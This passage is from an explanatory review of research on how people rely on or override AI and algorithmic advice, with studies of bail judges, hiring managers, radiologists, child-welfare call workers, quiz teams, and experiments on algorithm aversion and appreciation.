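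*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and showed no sign of becoming better at telling right advice from wrong. An aid that only makes people follow more advice will raise their scores whenever the AI is usually right. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, researchers often confuse changes in reliance with changes in the quality of decisions.

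Explanations have done little overall to improve accuracy. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help only when they let a person check the answer. If a program reports that a contract has no exit clause, a pointer to the section on termination lets a lawyer check by reading it, but a list of the words that influenced the program's answer is little help.

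People's habits are consistent with this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

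### A quiz with AI teammates

Experienced quiz players did much better at telling good advice from bad in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams, with 23 players in total, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always knowing which agent to pick.

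The teams missed help in 3.9% of 998 cases, or about 39. In all 998, the team's first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an agent's output, and a miss means that the team stuck with its wrong answer. The AI misled teams in 1.7% of 666 cases, or about 11. In those 666, the first answer was right, and being misled means that the team gave it up for a wrong one. Because the two rates have different denominators, the counts are a better guide, and by that measure missed help cost more answers. (The counts may not be exact, since the two groups add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.)

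In some situations, the teams did worse than both averages. When at least one agent agreed with the team's right answer, as happened in 604 of the 666 cases, the team rarely gave it up. In the 62 cases where neither agent agreed, teams gave up the right answer about eight times, or 12.9%. Similarly, about 20 of the 39 misses came from 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Teams seem to have considered how many supported each answer as well as judging the answers themselves.

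Teams did learn, however, which agent to trust when the two disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end. In the rounds where agents could answer without permission, eight of the nine teams also gained points by deciding when to silence an agent, although only 9% of their decisions to silence one came at the best moment.

The quiz was unusually favourable to learning because players soon found out whether an answer was right, whereas doctors and judges often wait months to find out or never do. The question writers also deliberately set problems on which people and AI would have different strengths. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. Stronger agents would probably leave the players less to add.

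Learning when to rely on a system also depends on the errors it makes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people used an AI to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. Their reliance became more appropriate over time with a model trained on balanced data, but a model trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this improvement.

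### Confidence scores and answering first

An accurate confidence score would make it much easier to decide when to rely on a system. Someone who is right 80% of the time on a type of question could keep their own answer when the system is 60% sure and switch when it is 95% sure.

The agents' confidence scores in the quiz were not accurate enough to guide these decisions. When the team and the agents disagreed, going by the agents' confidence was little better than chance. On one question, one agent was 93% confident in "carbon", while the other was 87% confident in the right answer, "nitrogen". Different people had built the agents, so the scores were not on a common scale. In 307 cases, teams changed their answer and the agents' agreement did not settle it. Teams relied on confidence in about 11 of these cases and were right in about six. They relied on their own knowledge in 75% of the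 307 cases and were right in 91% of those. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists showing an AI's uncertainty among the aids that had no effect, though an uncertainty estimate that people can interpret and that tracks real errors might do better.

Another approach is to make people answer before they see the advice, so that they can't just copy it. The same review found benefits from "cognitive forcing", which covers designs that make people think about a problem before accepting advice. But Fogliato and colleagues, who asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's forecast immediately. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so answering first may have had some effect despite the similar results. It did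 not help the physicians in the heart-sound study either.

People who answer first may also end up defending their answer. Quiz teams that were confident in a wrong first answer missed help in 16.9% of 178 cases, compared with 1.1% of 820 cases for teams that were unsure. Confident teams might have ignored the advice anyway, so this doesn't prove that answering first caused the problem. But it suggests that a rule meant to prevent over-reliance also needs testing for under-reliance.

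### Systems that stay silent

A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the system that scored 85 out of 100 gave no advice on 20 questions, including ten of the 15 it would have got wrong. Its remaining advice would be right on 75 of 80 questions, or 94%. People would see fewer wrong answers, but would get no help on ten questions the system would have answered correctly.

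Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react when an AI withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before hearing from the AI. One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two.

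Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% of those given constant advice accepted this final advice, compared with 53.3% of those whose AI sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The second group was about three times as large, so the two effects nearly cancel out across all participants, and a company that looked only at the average would conclude that silence made no difference.

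Withholding advice on some questions seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience. On questions they had first got wrong, they initially accepted the advice about 57% of the time in one group and 61% in the other. Acceptance later fell to 41% among those who got constant advice and rose to 67% among those who got it only sometimes. The experts also found the quieter AI less mentally tiring, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

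All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers chose at random which questions the system would give no advice on. The results are therefore evidence that withholding some advice can reduce under-reliance among confident people, but they can't show how it affects over-reliance. People might check the advice less if they assume that the system gives it only when its confidence is high.

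### When checking is not worth the effort

Case-by-case judgment helps most when the person and the system are good at different things. Suppose instead that a system is right in 980 of 1,000 cases and a person in 800, and that their errors are independent. The person is right and the system wrong in 16 cases. Finding all 16 would mean reviewing all 1,000, which at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or more than five hours for every error removed.

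That is also the best possible result. A person who corrected half of the 16 errors, but wrongly overrode the system in 2% of the 196 cases where only the system was right, would remove eight errors and add about four. Each error avoided on balance would take about 20 hours of work. That may be worthwhile to avoid a missed tumour, but not a misfiled invoice.

In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the AI normally classified about 86% of reviews correctly, while participants alone classified about 55% correctly. If participants had seen a typical mix of reviews and treated the advice as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 64% without explanations and 68% with them, assuming independent errors. Explanations would have improved their judgment, but they could have scored about 86% by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier hotel-review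 experiment by Lai and Tan and found that even a perfect choice between the person's answer and the AI's barely beat the AI alone.

It may be better to check only the cases that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose the system gets 980 of 1,000 cases right and flags 25, including ten of its 20 errors. A person who takes over those 25 cases and gets 80% of them right will cut the ten errors to five in about two hours. The person doesn't need to be good at spotting bad advice, because the system has already picked the cases, but does need to be more accurate than the system on those cases. If they are hard for people too, and the person gets only 60% right, there will still be ten errors among them.

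## Whether professionals do better when they overrule the system

People who disagree about how much freedom professionals should have to override a system could settle part of the dispute by counting how many overrides turn out to be right. But a decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. A judge who jails a defendant against a program's advice will never learn whether that person would have come back to court. Employers don't find out how the applicants they turned away would have done, and a patient who gets the all-clear may never have another scan to check the result.

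### Outcomes nobody can see

Ignoring cases whose outcomes are unknown can make a system look better than it is. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants before trial. Judges release 90 of them, and nine of the 90 (10%) miss court. The judges may have jailed the other ten for good reasons that the algorithm didn't consider. If five of those ten would have missed court, then 14% of the algorithm's releases would have missed court, rather than the 10% in the court's records.

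*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Courts assign many cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had an algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until as many people were jailed as under the strict judges. One simulation suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The working-paper version (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) reported similar results in national data and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were a signal.

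However, the study compares judges working without the algorithm to the algorithm alone, so it does not show what happens when judges see the algorithm's advice and can reject it.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in that position. They had data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A risk score, calculated from facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They therefore jailed about 3,800 defendants against the algorithm's advice and released about 3,300 against it. (Defendants who couldn't pay their bail count as jailed.)

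A judge can reduce misconduct just by jailing more people, which takes no skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. At a fixed rate, overrides amount to swaps, in which the judge jails one person the algorithm would have released and releases another it would have jailed. A swap reduces misconduct only if the person jailed is the riskier of the two.

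For this comparison, the researchers needed the algorithm's true misconduct rate, including defendants whom judges had jailed. They estimated it from the differences between judges. In the example of 100 defendants, suppose that when judges release 80, 6% of those released miss court, and when judges release 90, 10% do. A straight line through those two points reaches 14% when everyone is released. In the real data, the line reached 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

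One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. This amounted to roughly 750 more defendants over three and a half years, with no fewer people in jail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

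The law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have been pursuing another goal, such as preventing violence, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at violent arrests or only at missed court dates. The estimate depends on extending a line to a point that few judges reach, but other ways of extending it gave similar estimates.

### Hiring managers and shopkeepers

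The evidence on hiring has a similar gap, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) partly filled this gap in *Discretion in Hiring* by studying applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month.

"Discretion in Hiring" examines 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. They judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after only 99 days and the firms paid for training that often took weeks.

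After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Workers' stays were 6% to 7% shorter where a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Compared with red applicants hired as exceptions, the greens whom managers had first passed over stayed about 14% longer and the yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired as exceptions, a difference that could be due to chance. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers, which could have been a reasonable trade.

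Some of these exceptions may not have been overrides, because Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. A manager whose green applicants had all turned down offers would look like one who had ignored them. Passed-over applicants who eventually got a job may also have been better than those who never did. The results held in applicant pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy, which makes the problem of unseen offers less serious.

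Managers who were free to ignore the test still did better with it than without it. At locations with an average exception rate, employees stayed about 26% longer after the test was introduced. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, they stayed about 9% longer. Overriding the test seems to have removed much of its benefit but not all of it, so a firm that rejected the test because its managers would misuse it would have been worse off.

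Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) measured the effect of overrides more directly, through an experiment that let merchants at a car-parts retailer overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides significantly reduced profit overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products in their growth stage but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so merchants' knowledge of the market adds more.

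### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read old chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced specialists supplied a reference diagnosis for every case, so no outcomes were missing, although the specialists could be wrong. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86%.

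Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a disease was absent made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain ones made them less accurate. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had confidently ruled a disease out. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists'.

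Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds, then sees a shadow that makes disease four times as likely as not. The AI also puts the odds at four to one, based on the same shadow. The odds should stay at four to one, an 80% chance of disease, because the AI's prediction adds no new evidence. A doctor who treated the two readings as independent would multiply the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%.

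In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a doctor's decisions worse than they would be without AI. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* similarly reports that four commercial tools saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds a case but did not make them more accurate.

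*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment, using 15 findings per X-ray instead of the main analysis's two and counting right and wrong answers. By this measure, accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate on their own, and also if they were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their real accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more. These are only correlations, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

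These results come from an experiment with old cases. It is much harder to find out who was right in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year but only 12% in the second, either because they had learned that the AI was usually right or because they had stopped checking its results.

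Follow-up scans can't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot by then. Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced, so any effect on them was probably small, but that doesn't show whether the overrides did good or harm.

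### Call workers who noticed a fault

The best evidence of people overriding a system well comes from a computer glitch at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, which it calculates from public records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. One of its measures is the chance that a child will have to leave home. When the score on that measure was among the highest, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

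For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for information that was in the records, so the program displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

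The workers had heard the call and could look up the records themselves. If a family's file listed several earlier cases and the program had counted none, a worker could see that the score was too low. Such an error, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, is a fact that anyone can check.

Using the recalculated score as the standard also avoided the problem of missing outcomes, since what happens to a child depends partly on whether anyone investigates. But it limits what the study can prove, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones and a correct score can still be a bad forecast. The workers noticed many of the program's faults, but they may not have done better than a properly working program would have.

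### Why two good judges can be worse than one

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below whichever of the two did better alone. Together they did better than either alone on tasks where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in content-creation tasks.

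These experiments tested systems from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems would score very differently. The pattern is still informative because people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

People's biases are only part of the reason. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining two forecasts is risky even when both forecasters know exactly how reliable they are. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of a disease in 100 patients, as follows.

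| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | disease |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | no disease |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | no disease |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | disease |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 75 patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, 60 have it, and of the 25 given a 40% chance, ten do. The same is true of the AI. Each alone diagnoses 75 of the 100 patients correctly. Following whoever is more confident when they disagree, which here means preferring an 80% chance of disease to a 60% chance of no disease, gets only 60 right. This is because, in this example, the more confident of the two is always wrong when they disagree.

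Peng and colleagues showed that any fixed rule for combining two forecasters' calibrated estimates will do worse than both forecasters in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same one. The rule can safely switch to the other forecaster only when that forecaster is certain, because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is right. This supports letting a person override a system's obvious mistakes, but not letting them override it on a strong hunch.

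The theorem doesn't rule out successful teamwork. In the table, following the *less* confident of the two in every disagreement would get 90 patients right. But nobody could know this without records of how past disagreements turned out, so people need feedback to learn when to overrule the system.

### Feedback

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no chance to learn this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only ten had a condition in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

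The table shows estimates of how well people working with AI performed compared with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which cover the most plausible values under the analysis.

| Condition | Hedges' *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
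| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The only clear result in the table is that people who got explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person or the system alone. The two positive estimates could both be zero. The contrast between explanations with and without feedback is stronger, at 0.60, with a 97% probability that feedback goes with better results. But no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time, but the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 measurements.

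If feedback does matter this much, missing outcomes are a problem for professionals as well as researchers. A bail judge may hear when a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Years of this experience could make a judge more cautious without making the judge any better at predicting which defendants would commit crimes. That would fit Angelova and colleagues' finding that the judges who beat the algorithm had no more years of experience than the rest.

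There is still little evidence on how well professionals work with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies found in a search up to June 2025, all of which tested models that are now well behind the best. Pooling the two studies that measured diagnostic accuracy suggests that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Two studies of broader scores for diagnosis and treatment found an average gain of 4.9 percentage points, though the result in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Some studies also tested the model alone, and adding a clinician did not always improve on its performance.

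### What good overriders know

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on everything the algorithm considered. The two groups of judges also had similar backgrounds and politics, except that those who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to pretrial officers' warnings that some defendants were a danger to others. Soon after hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for serious violence, they jailed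 more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

A court would have trouble limiting overrides to its best judges because it is hard to tell who they are. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify them. It may be more practical to restrict the reasons for an override. The court could require judges to name a specific fact that the algorithm did not use, then check later whether overrides for that reason had turned out well.

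In the other studies, too, people helped most where they had information the system lacked. The merchants did best with products that had little sales history, the radiologists benefited from clinical histories, and the call workers could see records that had not reached the program.

Better AI will take away some of these advantages. The 2019 chest X-ray system received only the image, but a language model can also read the patient's notes, and Microsoft's diagnostic system requests the history itself. The call workers' advantage should last longer, because even a more capable system can't use records it never receives. As systems improve, good overrides may depend less on expert judgment and more on noticing that the system has received wrong or incomplete information.

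### A trial with three arms

The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned cases to the system alone, to a professional alone, or to a professional who sees the system's recommendation and can override it. None of the field studies made this comparison on real outcomes. Angelova and colleagues had no judges working without the algorithm, and Hoffman and colleagues had no firm that hired strictly by the test. Agarwal and colleagues could compare all three, but only on old X-rays, with a panel's opinion as the standard for accuracy. The Swedish breast-screening trial measured real outcomes but had no group in which the software decided alone.

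Random assignment would solve the problem of missing outcomes. The three groups would be alike at the start, so researchers could compare their total misconduct without knowing what any particular jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers would have to hold the release rate equal across the groups, or decide how much misconduct must be prevented to justify keeping one more person in jail.

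Angelova and colleagues' estimates imply a misconduct rate of about 14% under the algorithm and 16% with overrides. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, such a trial would need only about 3,500 released defendants in each of its three groups, or about 14 months of the city's cases in total. It would need more defendants if results varied a lot between judges.

Researchers could also learn more from the same cases by having professionals in the system-only group write down what they would have done. They could then compare cases in which a professional wanted to override the system but could not with cases in which a professional did override it. In the bail data, that would focus the comparison on the 18% of cases where the judge and the algorithm disagreed.

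The system-only group is the hardest part of the trial to justify, since a doctor who is sure that the software has missed a tumour can't be told to stay silent. A second doctor could review each disputed case before anyone acted on it, but the trial would then be testing the system combined with that review. Retailers could run the trial without a second review much sooner, because a bad stock order costs money and the shop can correct it the following month.

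## How people decide whether to take automated advice

Bail judges rejected more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain someone, while radiologists looking for blood clots ended up rejecting only 12% of an AI's positive results. Psychologists have tried to find out why people accept or reject automated advice, but their two best-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while in the other, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

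### Betting on a model that makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people in a university laboratory act as admissions officers. The participants read details of real business school applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated the percentile at which each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model did the same task with the same information.

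Three of the four groups began with 15 practice applicants. One group made forecasts and learned the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both sets of forecasts. Participants in all four groups then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

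The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on their own forecasts.

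The result held in a different task, in which 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as people's (4.3 ranks against 8.3). The result also held when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it.

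Part of the reason is that people expected far too much of the model. Those who had no practice in the airline task thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. It got six. Practice therefore made people's beliefs about the model more accurate, even though it made their choices worse. People also expected too much of themselves. Without practice, they thought they would get 17 states right, but they got two. Practice lowered that estimate as well, but they forgave their own errors more easily. Even among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

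Most people who were equally confident in the model and in the human forecaster bet on the human, especially after seeing the model's results.

### A small amount of control

Participants in these studies thought the model weighed information more consistently than people did, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting overlooked candidates. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people disliked being unable to step in when the model seemed wrong. They tested this in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by letting some participants change the model's forecasts. The table shows how many participants chose to use the model in three of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

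| Task and participants | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| School test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | not tested |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where permission to move the model's forecasts of test scores by two percentiles raised uptake almost as much as permission to move them by ten. The forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of two could correct little of that error. People seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecasts than about being able to fix them.

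Small adjustments also did little harm to accuracy. In a fourth experiment, forecasts were off by an average of 18.2 percentiles when people used the model unchanged, 17.9 when they adjusted it slightly, and 24.5 when they relied on themselves. If those errors had applied in the first experiment in the table, raising uptake from 32% to 76% would have reduced the average error from 22.5 percentiles to 19.5. Even if the adjustments had made the model's forecasts three percentiles worse, people would still have done better overall than when they had to use the model unchanged or not at all.

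In the airline task, people who could change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount did no better than those who could change none, although far more of them used the model. Self-selection may explain part of this, since the people in that group who rejected the model were unusually poor forecasters.

Control also made people more tolerant of errors. After a round in which they could adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. An organisation that bans overrides to protect a system's accuracy may therefore lose more from people refusing to use it than it gains from preventing bad overrides. This argument applies only where people can refuse, and it supports allowing small adjustments more strongly than unlimited ones.

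### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only the description of where it came from. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

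If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, which was one pound off. People gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (38% against 26%).

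Experts on judgment predicted the opposite result. The researchers showed the attraction experiment to 119 academics, most of them from the field's main mailing list, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's advice, but participants gave it 11 points less.

### Why the two sets of results differ

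Participants in the labelling experiments compared an algorithm with other people and had not seen either make a mistake. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants compared an algorithm with themselves, and many had seen it make errors. To test how much the comparison matters, Logg and colleagues gave the airline task to 403 people who knew nothing about past performance. They found that 88% preferred to be paid according to the model's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, and 66% when it was their own.

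People's high opinion of themselves explains some of the resistance, but a majority still chose the model until they saw it err. This is consistent with the earlier studies, where people who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred it or were about evenly divided. Just being told that the model is imperfect may also put people off. In the follow-up with the same airline task, participants learned that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of forecasts and the pay.

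Professionals usually compare a system with their own judgment and see its errors as they use it, so their situation is closer to the one in which people turned against the model. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their job, and compared them with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12% chance to a cyber-related event that happened. The finding that professionals discounted all advice is firmer, and it is consistent with the finding that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

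### "My case is different"

Some people refuse an algorithm because they think it will overlook what is unusual about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both groups heard that the provider had been equally accurate in the past. In further experiments, people who considered themselves more unusual than others resisted AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when people were choosing for somebody else.

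That last result is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because if computers fail to account for individual differences, they should fail to account for other people's too.

Resistance may also depend on whether a task seems to have a right answer. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Describing a subjective task as measurable made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. But the pattern doesn't hold for every subjective task. Predicting attraction is very subjective, yet people in the attraction experiment gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, possibly because they were predicting a number and not asking what they themselves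 should want.

### Doctors who never find out

People can also reject good advice without disliking machines. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan modelled a decision maker who supervises a machine and learns about it only from cases in which she acts. For example, a doctor who does a biopsy finds out whether there was a tumour, but she may never find out if she decides against one.

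A simplified example shows how the doctor can stop learning about the machine. Suppose the machine sometimes recommends a biopsy when she would not do one. She thinks it is equally likely to be good, meaning right in 80% of these disputes, or poor, meaning right in 40%. She does the biopsy unless she thinks the machine is probably wrong. At first she puts its chance of being right at 60%, so she goes ahead. If the first two biopsies find nothing, the probability that the machine is good falls from 50% to 10%, and its chance of being right next time falls to 44%. She then stops doing these biopsies, so she gets no more evidence and her opinion never changes.

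A good machine that is wrong in 20% of its disputes with a doctor has a 4% chance of being wrong in the first two (0.2 × 0.2), and this or a longer unlucky run can lead to lasting distrust. Misplaced trust can also last, because if the machine advises against a biopsy and the doctor agrees, a tumour will go undetected until it causes symptoms.

In De Véricourt and Gurkan's full model, the doctor can also remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine but never giving up on it. In other cases, she wrongly concludes that the machine is better than she is. Someone who saw only her decisions might diagnose algorithm aversion or automation bias, even though she has reasoned correctly from incomplete evidence. She needs to know what happened to the patients she sent home, rather than be told to trust the machine more or less. A hospital could find this out by offering some of those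 patients a later scan.

### Two large reviews

Researchers have since combined hundreds of these comparisons. They measure preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations. Here, a positive *d* means that people responded better to AI than to humans, and a negative *d* means the opposite.

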